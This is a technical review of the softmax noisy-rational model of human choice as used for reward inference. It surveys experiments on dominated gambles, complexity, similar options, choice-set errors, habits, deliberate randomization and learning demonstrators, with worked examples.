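The last row of the table is an easy choice between a 45% chance of 20 and a 50% chance of 20. The second gamble is better for anyone who prefers more money to less, and economists say that it dominates the first. The softmax still predicts that people will take the worse gamble 30% of the time, because its prediction depends only on the gap of 1 in expected value. Range-scaled noise predicts 44%, which is even less plausible.

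Loomes and Sugden found that people choose dominated gambles, but rarely. The model with normal noise predicted more of these mistakes than people made, and the random-preference model failed because it predicts none. The obvious fix for the random-preference model is to add a small lapse rate. Wilcox makes a similar change to the other models by assuming that people choose a dominated gamble only when they lapse, so that they choose it with probability ε/2. He cites Moffatt and Peters (2001), who found significant evidence of lapses even in experiments with no dominated options.

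This works only if people notice the dominance. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, offered a choice between these two gambles:

- a 5% chance of $6, a 3% chance of $91 and a 92% chance of $99
- a 2% chance of $6, a 3% chance of $8 and a 95% chance of $99

The second gamble dominates the first, but most people chose the first, perhaps because it shows two large prizes and only one small one. All the noise models above predict that people who value the gambles correctly will choose a dominated option at most half the time, so the mistake must come partly from how people evaluate the gambles. In *Noise and Bias*, a talk from March 2026, Carlos Alós-Ferrer models people as mixing noisy value maximisation with simpler shortcuts, and reports two experiments which suggest that neither is sufficient alone.

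### Noise that grows with complexity

If people rarely miss an obvious dominance but often miss a hidden one, the difficulty of a comparison may affect the error rate more than the gap in value does. Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, measured this difficulty directly. They showed people 2,220 pairs of gambles and paid a fixed bonus for identifying the one with the higher average payment. Because each pair had a known right answer, they could count errors and find which features of a pair predicted them.

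The most important feature by far was excess dissimilarity. To calculate it, we line up the two gambles' outcomes from worst to best, average the absolute differences, and subtract the difference in average payment. For 10 against a coin flip between 6 and 12, the differences are 4 and 2, which average 3, so the excess is 2. For 10 against a coin flip between 0 and 18, it is 8. It is 0 whenever one gamble dominates the other, as a 50% chance of 20 dominates a 45% chance of 20. The measure therefore accounts for both the difficulty of comparing wide gambles and the rarity of dominated choices. But it is also 0 for Birnbaum and Navarrete's pair, so it does not explain every error.

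Enke and Shubatt combined this feature with others, such as the number of possible outcomes and how close the averages were, into an index of complexity. They applied the index to about a million ordinary choices between gambles, including the data of Peterson and colleagues. From the simplest problems to the most complex, the rate of choosing the gamble with the lower average rose by 35 to 39 percentage points, and so did the rate of answering a repeated question inconsistently.

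They also let β depend on complexity in a logistic model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(c) (V(A) − V(B))))

where c is the complexity index and β falls as c rises. This takes one extra parameter and improved the fit by 14%, which was more than they gained from adding every part of prospect theory, the best-known rival to expected utility. With a fixed β, the models predicted too many errors on simple problems and too few on complex ones.

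The index is based on the assumption that whatever makes averages hard to compare also makes people's own preferences hard to work out. Enke and Shubatt found that people felt less sure of their ordinary choices when the index was high, which is reasonable but indirect evidence for this assumption.

An analyst who ignores complexity can mistake it for a preference. In the table's range-scaled figures, choices are noisier when the gambles are wider. People who care only about averages choose a coin flip between 6 and 12 over a certain 10 30% of the time, and a flip between 0 and 18 43% of the time. An analyst who assumed a fixed β would conclude that they like risk. If the certain payment were 8, they would choose the narrow gamble 70% of the time and the wide one 57%, and the same analyst would conclude that they dislike risk.

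A mistake cost participants the same fixed bonus whether the averages were close together or far apart, yet they made more errors when the averages were close. So at least part of the link between the gap and the error rate in the softmax must come from how easy the gap is to see rather than from what a mistake costs. Raising the payment for each point raises the cost of an error without making the better option easier to find, which could help explain why the students in Nairobi, whose bonuses rose a hundredfold, made about as many errors as before on most tasks.

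### From gambles to sequences of actions

None of these experiments involved a sequence of actions, so applying them to demonstrations takes some judgement.

Lapses very probably carry over, and may be more common when people have to act quickly. In the sliding-marker task of Ghosal and colleagues, the chance of missing a key press probably has little to do with the cost of the next tile. A lapse term also limits how much a single slip can distort the inference. The softmax with β = 4 gave the trip on the hill road a probability of at most one in nine million. If the commuter also picks one of the three roads at random on 2% of trips, the probability can't fall below 0.7%. For the sliding marker, it would make more sense to assume that the marker keeps moving in the same direction during a lapse than that it moves in a random one.

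Range-scaled noise is harder to transfer. If two routes have guaranteed payoffs, the gap between them is the whole range, so Δ/R is always 1 and the formula gives the same error rate for a gap of 1 point as for a gap of 40. We could instead use the range of scores on the whole map. On any one map this is the softmax, but β would have to halve when the scores run from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 50. An experimenter could test this by adding a very valuable but unreachable square and checking whether people's other choices become noisier.

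The finding that harder comparisons produce more errors probably holds for routes too, which supports letting β vary with the state. The formula for gambles does not help directly, because excess dissimilarity is 0 for any two certain totals, however long it takes to add them up. Shubatt and Yang (2024) may offer a closer fit in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*. They extend the idea to options with several attributes and to delayed payments, and argue that people find it easier to compare options that are similar feature by feature or close to dominance. On this view, a driver should rarely take a road that is both slower and uglier, but should often err between a fast road and a scenic one, even when the value gap is the same.

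In a sequence of choices, how much an action loses also depends on the errors that follow it. For example, a ten-step path along a cliff might carry a 50-point penalty for falling, while a safe detour loses 3 points. Someone who lapses on 2% of steps, and steps off the edge in half of those lapses, has about a 10% chance of falling and loses 4.8 points on average. If they know this about themselves, the detour is the better choice by 1.8 points. An analyst who uses the optimal Q, which assumes no later errors, would record the detour as a 3-point mistake.

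## What happens when options resemble each other

Choice theorists call the noisy-rational model's second claim, that adding an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged, independence of irrelevant alternatives. For any options x and y, and any choice set C that contains both,

P(x | C) / P(y | C) = P(x | {x, y}) / P(y | {x, y})

In the softmax, the two probabilities on the left share a denominator, which cancels and leaves exp(β(r(x) − r(y))). Seshadri and Ugander (2020) explain in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that no other kind of choice model has this property. If people's choices violate it, no change to β or the options' rewards will make the model fit.

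### The red bus and the blue bus

Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a blue bus the rest. The bus company then adds a red bus that differs only in color. Most of us would expect the commuter to keep driving half the time and split the other days between the buses. The softmax predicts that the commuter will choose each option a third of the time, because the odds between the car and the blue bus must stay at 1 to 1 and the red bus has the same value as the blue one.

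Gérard Debreu raised this problem in 1960, in a review of the book in which Luce proposed his axiom. According to *Debreu's choice model* (Blavatskyy, 2024), the original example was a choice between a Debussy quartet and Beethoven's eighth symphony under either of two conductors.

Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, give a version in which the ranking of the options reverses. A traveller who doesn't care about colour chooses any one bus over the train 60% of the time. Offered three buses and the train, the traveller might take each bus 20% of the time and the train 40%, so the train is now chosen more often than any single bus. Luce's rule would give the train only 18%.

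Both interpretations of the noise help explain why the model fails here. The Gumbel derivation assumes that each option gets an independent shock. But if the noise is unseen preference, a commuter who doesn't feel like taking a bus one day will like both colours less. If the noise is error, a commuter who misjudges how long the bus takes will misjudge it for both.

### Why routes are a hard case

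Trajectories nearly always have near-duplicates, since a small shift in any path gives another path that is almost as good. Suppose two ways round a lake are equally long, but the left way is a single footpath and the right way crosses a four-by-four grid of street blocks with 70 shortest routes. The trajectory form of the model gives all 71 routes the same probability, so it predicts that people go left 1.4% of the time. This holds for every β, because the routes are equally good. If the analyst redraws the map with blocks half the size, the right side has 12,870 routes and the prediction falls below 0.01%.

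The error carries over to the inferred reward. If people actually go left half the time, an analyst who assumes β = 1 has to conclude that the footpath is worth an extra log 70, or about 4.2 units, to them.

Applying the model to single actions with the optimal Q avoids this mistake, because the walker then chooses between two actions of equal value, left and right. Using the soft Q still produces the mistake, because the smooth maximum adds the same 4.2 units to the value of the streets. The optimal Q has a similar problem when the actions themselves are nearly identical, such as turning a steering wheel by 10 or 11 degrees.

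Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) point out in *LESS is More* that the trajectories of a robot arm form an uneven continuum. A path through open space has many more neighbouring paths than one through a narrow gap between two obstacles.

### A control trial instead of a known reward

Bobu and colleagues tested the prediction on people. They could tell participants to take a short route and avoid an obstacle, but participants might also prefer to pass the obstacle on a particular side. So they measured that preference in a control trial and used it to predict choices in a test trial.

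Eighty people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk each saw one set of routes, drawn on a grid with an obstacle in the middle. In the control trial, two mirror-image routes of the same length and colour went around the obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. A third, longer route went through the obstacle, to catch people who had ignored the instructions. The test trial added two more right-hand routes with the same length, colour and number of turns as the first one. Three people failed the attention check, leaving 40 in the control trial and 37 in the test trial.

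In the control trial, 47.5% chose the left route. This gives the ratio of the two routes' weights in the softmax:

λ = exp(β r(left)) / exp(β r(right)) = 0.475 / 0.525 ≈ 0.90

Neither model needs any other information about the reward, because the ratio λ already reflects β, the instructions and any personal preference for one side. If the three right-hand routes are equally good, the noisy-rational model predicts that λ / (λ + 3), or 23%, of people will go left in the test trial.

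The rival model, which Bobu and colleagues call LESS, reduces the weight of trajectories that resemble many others:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(φ(ξ))) / ∫ s(φ(ξ), φ(ξ′)) dξ′

Here φ(ξ) is a list of the trajectory's features, R is the reward, and s measures how similar two trajectories are. If the three right-hand routes count as full duplicates, each gets a third of its former weight, and the left route's predicted share stays at 47.5%.

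The observed share was 41% (15 of 37 people). The likelihood of that result is proportional to p¹⁵(1 − p)²², where p is the share a model predicts. The ratio of the two models' likelihoods favours LESS over the noisy-rational model by about 12 to 1.

This ratio overstates the evidence because it was calculated as if 47.5% were exact, when that figure comes from only 40 people. Fitting λ to both trials, separately for each model, lowers the ratio to about 4 to 1. The noisy-rational model then predicts 57% of people choosing left in the control trial and 30% in the test trial, not far from the observed results. Bobu and colleagues reported a significant difference from the 23% prediction (p < 0.05), but a test that allows for sampling error in both trials gives p ≈ 0.08.

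Differences between people could also explain the result, even if nobody violates independence. Suppose half the participants favour left by 10 to 1, the other half favour right by 10 to 1, and all of them follow the softmax. The group then goes left 50% of the time in the control trial and 40% in the test trial, which is close to the observed pattern. McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024), in *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, show that several other axioms can likewise hold for every individual and fail for the group. Each participant in the LESS study chose only once, so the data can't be used to tell the two explanations apart. Repeating the control trial would help distinguish them, because people with such strong preferences would make the same choice again 83% of the time, compared with about half the time if everyone were nearly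 indifferent.

The participants also picked from a set of drawn routes and could see that the three on the right were clustered together. A person steering around an obstacle never sees such a set. They may well choose a side first and work out the details later, which would make the noisy-rational prediction less accurate, but this experiment did not test that.

### Three remedies

Nested logit is a common remedy in economics. The analyst sorts the options into groups, and the model treats the person as choosing a group and then an option within it. In the version that Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, describe, with β set to 1, the value of a group is

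κ log Σ_i exp(r_i / κ)

where κ, between 0 and 1, measures how distinct the group's members are. At κ = 1 the model is the ordinary softmax, and as κ approaches 0 duplicates add nothing to a group's value. For the test trial above, it predicts a left share of λ / (λ + 3^κ). The noisy-rational prediction corresponds to κ = 1, the LESS prediction to κ = 0, and the observed 41% to κ ≈ 0.26.

The added assumption is that the analyst knows the groups. This is reasonable for cars and buses, but routes that split and rejoin do not divide neatly into groups. Independence still holds within each group.

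The attribute rule of Gul and colleagues allows groups to overlap. A person first picks an attribute and then an option that has it:

P(s | A) = Σ_x (w_x / Σ_y w_y) × (η_x(s) / Σ_t η_x(t))

where A is the choice set, w_x is the value of attribute x, and η_x(s) is the degree to which option s has it. The sums over x and y cover the attributes present in A, and the sum over t covers its options. For example, one airline flies to two destinations and two rivals fly to one each. A traveller who likes both destinations equally and doesn't care about airlines will choose the first airline 75% of the time against either rival alone, and 50% of the time against both. Luce's rule would turn those 75% figures into 60% for the three-way choice.

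To judge whether two options are duplicates, the analyst has to know which attributes matter to the person. Gul and colleagues stress that these attributes are subjective and must be inferred from choices. For example, a red bus and a blue bus are not duplicates for someone who loves red. This complicates inverse reinforcement learning, because the likelihood of a demonstration then depends on which attributes the person cares about, and that is part of what the demonstrations are supposed to reveal.

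LESS needs no groups, but it needs a list of features and a bandwidth, the distance in feature space over which two trajectories count as similar. Bobu and colleagues set the bandwidth from the spread of sampled trajectories, without using evidence about what people find similar.

The LESS formula can also behave oddly when a poor option resembles a good one. Suppose two very different roads are each worth 10, and a new road worth 6 has a similarity of 0.8 to the first. Identical roads have a similarity of 1. With β = 1, the softmax leaves the second road's share at almost 50%. LESS raises it to 64%, because the new road reduces the first road's weight while attracting almost no traffic.

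Experiments have also found an effect in the opposite direction. Adding a decoy that is clearly worse than one option makes that option more popular. This is the asymmetric dominance effect, which McCausland and colleagues call well documented. Nested logit and the attribute rule can't produce it either, because both are random utility models, in which a new option never increases the share of an existing one.

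Bobu and colleagues also used LESS to infer rewards. In simulations, inference was more accurate when it assumed whichever of the two models had generated the demonstrations. They then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a mug, in one task keeping it away from a laptop. A robot arm has too many possible trajectories to list, so the researchers had to use a sample for the denominator. They checked how much the inference varied across ten samples. For single demonstrations in the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers with samples of up to 100 trajectories, and there was no clear difference with 300 or more. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the other model was more consistent. They could not measure accuracy in these tasks because the true reward was unknown.

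### Assuming the wrong options

The denominator of the softmax can also include options the person never considered, or leave out ones they did. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who notices only an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger bag will conclude that the shopper likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

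Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of mistake in four grid worlds containing lava. The simulated person gave the best demonstration in their own choice set, and the robot interpreted it using a different choice set. The table shows the robot's average regret, which here means how much less reward it earned than a robot that knew the person's true choice set.

| Could the person choose the best option? | Robot's assumed choice set | Average regret |
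|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.06 |

The first two figures mirror each other because, if the person would pick the same option from either set, swapping the sets turns any loss into an equal gain. The average over both cases is therefore zero.

The last row is by far the worst because the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. Suppose the earlier commuter, who would prefer the motorway but doesn't know it exists, takes the river road instead of the hill road. An observer who assumes the choice was between the motorway and the river road will wrongly conclude that the commuter prefers the river road to the motorway. If the observer had also included the hill road, they would at least have learnt that the commuter prefers the river road to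 the hill road.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large choice set, and this example supports that advice better than the averages do. Each average comes from 24 simulated cases, the difference between −0.04 and zero could easily be due to chance, and a few extreme cases account for much of the 2.06. The choice sets were also mostly random. In one case with a more realistic bias, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed a larger set, and its regret was 0.67.

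The advice also conflicts with the lake example. Enlarging the choice set usually adds near-duplicates, which change the softmax's predictions even if nobody would notice the difference between the options. An analyst who assumes a large set probably also needs one of the three remedies.

### How much data a test needs

Hausman and McFadden, whose paper appeared in *Econometrica* in 1984, test independence by removing an option. They fit the model to all the choices, then fit it again to the people who chose from a smaller set A, and compare the two sets of coefficients, θ_C and θ_A:

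T = (θ_A − θ_C)ᵀ [cov(θ_A) − cov(θ_C)]⁻¹ (θ_A − θ_C)

If independence holds, the coefficients should be about the same, and T follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples.

Hausman and McFadden applied the test to 1,408 households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or none. When they removed the households without a dryer, the weight on running costs almost tripled, and the model's estimate of how heavily people discounted future savings fell from about 120% a year to 40%. The test statistic was 20.9, enough to reject the model at the 1% level, although they warn that the wrong explanatory variables could also cause a rejection.

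Detecting small violations requires large samples. In the three-option example, the softmax gives shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, while a nested logit with κ = 0.8 gives 51.1%, 21.5% and 27.4%. With 1,000 choices, the better version of the test detects this violation 80% of the time at the 5% level. At κ = 0.9, it detects the violation only 28% of the time.

Adding obvious duplicates makes the violation larger and so easier to detect. If people treat three right-hand routes exactly like one, a study designed like that of Bobu and colleagues needs roughly 50 people in each trial for an 80% chance of rejecting the noisy-rational model. If the true shares are the 47.5% and 41% observed in that study, it needs nearly 100.

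Testing independence in general is far harder, because the violation could be in any choice set. Seshadri and Ugander proved that if the test must cover every subset of n options, the number of choices needed in the worst case grows exponentially with n. Their lower bound roughly doubles with every two extra options. If the test covers only pairs, the bound grows in proportion to n, but such a test can't detect the red-bus problem, which appears only when a third option is added.

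They also report that existing tests of independence, including Hausman and McFadden's, have performed poorly in simulations. Cheng and Long found that data satisfying independence often failed the tests even in very large samples, while data violating it often passed.

McCausland and colleagues needed 1,040 participants to test several other axioms of choice on just five options, because they presented each of the 26 possible sets of two or more options to 40 different people. The 71 routes round the lake form more than 10²¹ such sets, so a study of routes has to choose which violations to look for. Passing a test for one violation is only weak evidence that the others are absent.

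## Whether errors are independent or repeat

Suppose we set the value of the commuter's motorway route at 10 and the river road at 9, and the commuter takes the river road every day from Monday to Thursday. At β = 1, the noisy-rational model gives the motorway a 73% chance on Friday, the same as on Monday, although most of us would expect the commuter to take the river road again.

The reason is in the way the model builds up the probability of a record, with one factor for each action and one for each change of state:

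P(s₁, a₁, …, s_t, a_t) = p(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × … × π(a_t | s_t)

To predict the next action, we divide this by the probability of everything that came before it. All the earlier factors cancel, which leaves

P(a_t | s₁, a₁, …, s_t) = π(a_t | s_t)

Given the current state, the model's prediction doesn't depend on the commuter's past choices. Refitting β each evening helps only a little, because four mistakes in four trips reduce the estimate to zero, and the model then predicts that the commuter is equally likely to choose either option on Friday.

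When the reward is unknown, an observer using the model can learn from repeated choices only by revising its beliefs about the reward. This is how the observer in an earlier example became more than 99% sure that a commuter who had never heard of the motorway preferred the river road.

### A distribution over policies

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, open with a similar commuter and propose that people choose a whole policy noisily, then stick to it. The probability of a policy π is

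P(π) ∝ P₀(π) × exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the total discounted reward that the policy earns on average, and P₀ is a base distribution that says how plausible each policy was before we considered the reward. Each observed action then updates the distribution by Bayes' rule:

P(π | s₁, a₁, …, s_t, a_t) ∝ P(π) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_t | s_t)

The prediction for the next action is the average of what the remaining policies would do, weighted by these probabilities.

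For P₀, Laidlaw and Dragan use a Dirichlet distribution in each state, with a concentration parameter α. As α rises, P₀ gives less weight to people who nearly always do the same thing in the same state and more to people who vary. The table shows the formula's results for the commuter with β = 1, where each policy's score is its average reward per trip.

| Days on the river road so far | Noisy-rational model | Policy distribution, α = 0.2 | Policy distribution, α = 1 |
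|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 27% | 79% | 61% |
| 4 | 27% | 95% | 81% |

Each figure is the predicted chance that the commuter takes the river road on the next trip. The policy distribution also supports much weaker conclusions about an unknown reward. With α = 0.2, an observer who starts at even odds and sees five trips on the river road is only 72% sure that the commuter prefers it, because a single habit could explain all five trips.

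The formula is less useful for predicting behavior across similar situations than in identical ones. The base distribution treats every state separately, so knowing someone's habit at one junction helps predict their habit at the next only if the two affect each other's returns. Laidlaw and Dragan's approximation probably adds some of the missing connection, because it uses a neural network of a kind that tends to treat similar states alike. The network takes the current state and a random vector z and returns action probabilities, so that each z stands for a different person. They train it to produce policies that earn a high return and differ from one another.

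### Predicting people in a kitchen game

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. They generated 50,000 simulated players from the policy distribution and trained a second network to predict each player's next action from everything that player had done so far. They scored its predictions on human games in three kitchen layouts, each game lasting about three minutes.

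By cross-entropy, the noisy-rational model did no better than random guessing in any of the three. The policy distribution did far better and came close to behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy recorded human actions. The cloned network had trained on other people's games in the same kitchen, while the policy distribution needed only the rules and the reward.

The comparison with chance puts the noisy-rational model at a disadvantage for two reasons. First, Laidlaw and Dragan did not fit β to human play. They set it to 10 for both models because lower values produced simulated players who scored almost nothing. At β = 0 the model guesses at random, so with β fitted to similar games it should do at least about as well as chance. Second, most of the human actions were "stay", which means doing nothing, and a model can score well by predicting "stay" most of the time. When Laidlaw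 and Dragan removed these actions, the noisy-rational model improved but remained behind the other two.

A version that updated on each player's actions but ignored the reward seemed to rival the full model until the "stay" actions were removed. It then did poorly, so knowing the reward helps. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from remembering what the player did earlier. In a simpler simulated task, walking back and forth round an obstacle, the policy distribution beat the noisy-rational model even for walkers who picked a side at random each time, because the noisy-rational model kept predicting that they would turn back halfway. Scoring the same policy distribution without its memory would show how much memory helps in Overcooked.

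The comparison with imitation learning is also incomplete, because the cloned network saw only the current state and so couldn't adapt to an individual player. A cloned network with a memory might have won clearly. Laidlaw and Dragan did train a new network on each player's moves during the game, but it generally did worse than the policy distribution. This suggests that three minutes of play is too little to learn from without some prior idea of what the player wants.

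### Slips, miscalculations and differences between people

Habits are one reason errors can depend on each other. To choose a likelihood, an analyst also has to know what causes the remaining variation, because at least three processes can produce records that look like softmax noise.

People sometimes work out the right answer and then press the wrong key. These slips come closest to what the noisy-rational model describes.

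People can also make random errors while working out the values. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (2016), Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues separated these errors from slips in the final choice by varying how much evidence people had to combine. Participants saw a sequence of 2 to 16 tilted patterns and judged which of two or three "decks" it came from. The variance of the noise rose almost linearly with the number of patterns, whereas such slips should add the same amount of noise however long the sequence is.

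Poor eyesight would also add noise with every pattern, but it could explain the results only if people misjudged angles by about 20 degrees. Drugowitsch and colleagues measured this directly and found a threshold of 2.4 degrees. Their model attributed 89% of the excess variability in one experiment and 96% in another to the mental calculation. The share depends on the task. In a visual search experiment, *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (2019) attributed 92.6% of the lost performance to computation when people could look for as long as they liked, but only about a third when the display was brief.

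If each step of a calculation adds independent noise of the same size, the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of steps. A driver who adds up 16 stretches of road would have roughly half the β of one who adds up four. That would be a reason to let β vary with the length of the calculation, much as Enke and Shubatt let it vary with the complexity of a gamble.

Random errors in learning can last. Suppose that after each motorway trip, the commuter moves their estimate of the motorway's value a fifth of the way towards the latest experience, plus some random error. After four more motorway trips, 41% of the error from one update remains. But if the error makes the motorway look worse than the river road, the commuter may stop taking the motorway, never correct the estimate, and so repeat the same mistake every day.

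Fitting only one β mixes this learning noise with noise in choosing. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (2023) fitted the two separately and found that, in one of its three conditions, participants chose more variably than in the others but learnt more precisely.

The third process is the pooling of people who differ. Among 100 commuters, for example, 72 might always take the motorway, 27 always take the river road and one always take the hill road. Their pooled choices would fit the softmax with β = 1 almost perfectly, although none of them ever varies. The model would forecast traffic well, but it would predict that any one commuter chooses different roads on two successive days 41% of the time, when the true figure is zero. Estimating a separate β for each person doesn't solve this, because modelling someone who always takes the river road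 requires a different policy or a different reward.

### Giving the same person the same choice again

An experimenter can tell these processes apart by putting the same person in the same situation several times. The table shows what each process predicts and which likelihood would suit it.

| Source of variation | When the same situation returns | How to check | Suitable likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
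| Slip in choosing | A fresh chance of error | Error rate does not depend on the length of the calculation | Softmax or lapses |
| Noise in computing or learning | A fresh error if the person recalculates, the same error if they remember the answer | Vary the length of the calculation and the time between repeats | β that falls with length, or values that drift |
| Stable habit, belief or taste | The same choice | Compare people with each other | A distribution over policies, or separate parameters for each person |

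Loomes and Sugden's formula, 2p(1 − p), gives how often two answers to the same situation should disagree if errors are independent, where p is the chance of picking the worse option. Errors that repeat reduce the disagreement without changing p, so the formula can also be used to measure repetition. At p = 0.3, independent errors give 42% disagreement, and a fixed response to each situation gives none.

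Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, applied this to 65 students choosing between two slot machines. In each game, the students had to play each machine a set number of times, then chose freely. Unknown to the students, every game came up twice, several minutes apart, with identical payouts in the forced plays. Their disagreement rates fell between zero and the rate that independent errors would produce.

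Wang and Wilson then split the noise in each person's choices into a part that was the same in both copies of a game and a part that was drawn separately for each copy. The repeated part made up about 14% of the variance, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%. Simulations showed that their method underestimates the standard deviation of the repeated part by about a third. Correcting for this would raise the repeated part's share of the variance from 14% to roughly a quarter.

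Even the corrected figure leaves out some repeated errors. The model had separate terms for each person's preference for the left or right machine and for the less familiar one, so neither preference counts as noise here. Some of the "fresh" part may also be predictable from something other than the payouts, such as where the person was looking.

Drugowitsch and colleagues repeated their sequences too. About a third of the suboptimality came from consistent biases, such as giving too much weight to the latest patterns, and about two-thirds from variation that did not repeat.

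Both experiments suggest that independent noise is a reasonable first approximation for short, unfamiliar judgements. They provide much less evidence about tasks like driving to work or playing Overcooked, where people repeatedly meet similar situations and have time to form habits. Even a modest repeated component of the error matters more as the number of demonstrations grows, because only independent errors average out.

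### Varying on purpose

Some people deliberately give different answers to the same question. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked people to choose between pairs of lotteries and paid them for one randomly selected round. In one part of the experiment, people answered each question three times, far apart and without warning. In another, they answered each question three times in a row and were told about the repetition in the instructions.

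When repeats of a question were far apart, 90% of participants changed their answer at least once. When the repeats were in a row, 71% still did. Misreading and changing tastes seem unlikely explanations for the second result, because participants had answered the same question seconds earlier. Among those who changed their answers when the repeats were in a row, 79% said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, often to spread their risk. At least once, 29% of participants paid a small fee to have a simulated coin flip determine their answer.

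Paying for a coin flip between two lotteries is difficult to reconcile with the noisy-rational model. Under expected utility, the flip is worth the average of the two lotteries, so it can never be better than the preferred one, and the fee makes it worse. A person who pays for it must either value the mixture more than either lottery or want to avoid deciding. Under the softmax, the resulting variation would count as error, or as evidence that the lotteries are nearly equal in value. In *Ranges of Randomization* (2023), Agranov and Ortoleva let people randomise in a list of choices where one option's value changed from row to row, and most people chose to do so over very wide ranges of value.

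Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a random utility model could also explain why people changed their answers to consecutive questions they knew to be identical, if their tastes shift even between those questions. The i.i.d. shocks that the softmax assumes would produce such shifts, though the questionnaire and the coin make this explanation less convincing.

Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the experiment while recording how people moved the mouse. They found similar rates of variation, 84% for distant repeats and 65% for repeats in a row. For repeats in a row, the mouse took a more direct path after the first answer, as if people were carrying out a plan. For distant repeats, the paths stayed about as indirect as on the first answer, which Adamo and Coricelli interpret as a sign that people were balancing their choices over time. This evidence is rather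 indirect, and a better test would be whether choosing one lottery makes a person less likely to choose it next time.

If people do balance their choices, making an error once makes them less likely to repeat it, whereas habit makes them more likely to. For two options that someone chooses equally often, a habit of answering each question the same way gives 0% disagreement between repeats, independent noise gives 50%, and strict alternation gives 100%. But deliberate variation probably matters less in calibration tasks with fixed, announced points. Agranov and Ortoleva saw it almost only in questions where neither lottery was clearly better, and people have nothing to hedge when one route is worth more points. Some of the variation is also accidental, since 24% of Adamo and Coricelli's participants changed their answer even on questions where one lottery was better in every respect.

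### Demonstrators who are still learning

A commuter who has just moved to the city may try every road before settling on one. The commuter learns from the early trips, but they mislead an observer who treats all trips as equally good evidence of what the commuter wants. Suppose the commuter picks between the motorway and the river road at random for ten trips, then follows the softmax with a value gap of 1. An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout would estimate the gap at about 0.64 after 30 trips and 0.94 after 200.

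Some of this early variation is useful. The students in Wang and Wilson's study chose the machine with the lower average payout more often when they had six free choices left than when they had one. Learning about a machine is worth more when more choices remain, so part of what looks like a lower β may be sensible exploration.

The policy distribution also predicts learners poorly, because it assumes that the policy never changes. After four days on the river road, the commuter in the first table might discover the motorway and take it every day after that. With α = 0.2, the model would still give the river road a probability above one half after three days on the motorway, and its prediction would change only after the fourth.

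*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can prove about the reward in this situation. It considers two kinds of learner. One is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero over time. In general, an observer can learn only the best action from such a learner's choices. For example, someone who takes the motorway every day from the start has no regret whether the other roads are worthless or just as good. The record of choices is the same in both cases, so no method can tell from it how much the person likes the other roads.

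Finding the best action is easier, because the observer can assume that the learner's last action is best. With rewards between 0 and 1, this rule's total loss is at most 1 more than the learner's.

The other kind of learner chooses by softmax from estimated rewards that gradually approach the true ones. Here the observer can recover the whole reward function, up to a constant, by counting how often the learner takes each action:

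R_t(a) = (1/β) × log(share of choices so far that went to a) + constant

Early mistakes remain in the data, but their share shrinks as choices accumulate. If the total error in the learner's estimates grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's total error grows at about the same rate, so the average error per choice goes to zero. An analyst with enough data could then use the standard likelihood and ignore the learning. But this guarantee requires a known β, and it weakens when some actions are rare. For the commuter with three roads, the hill road gets about 1.3% of trips at β = 1, which multiplies the bound on the error by roughly 75.

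These are theorems, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not test them on people. Both kinds of learner also eventually settle on the better option. Neither guarantee applies to a commuter who never tries the motorway, or who gives up on it after one bad trip, and who may keep losing a point a day for years.

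## Limited foresight, false beliefs and attitudes to risk

A commuter who takes the river road because they have never heard of the motorway is making the right choice given what they know, not a random error. The noisy-rational model cannot represent this, because its fourth claim is that people value every action correctly. An analyst who doubts that claim can keep the softmax but replace Q with Q̃, the value the person acts on. Q̃ may leave out distant consequences, rest on a false belief, ignore an obstacle or include a dislike of risk.

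When the experimenter sets the reward, a majority choosing the wrong option is strong evidence against the standard model. At any positive β, the softmax makes the best action the most likely one, and averaging over people with different βs doesn't change that. So if most people choose a worse action, either something has distorted their values or they care about something besides the announced reward. A weaker bias is harder to detect. If it only reduces the share of correct choices from 90% to 70%, a lower β may fit just as well.

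### Looking only a few steps ahead

A person with a planning depth of h adds up the rewards of the next h steps and guesses the rest:

Q_h(s, a) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + … + γ^(h−1) r_(h−1) + γ^h V̂(s_h) ]

where r_k is the reward k steps from now and V̂ is a rough guess at the value of the state reached after h steps. In the simplest version V̂ is zero, so nothing beyond the horizon counts.

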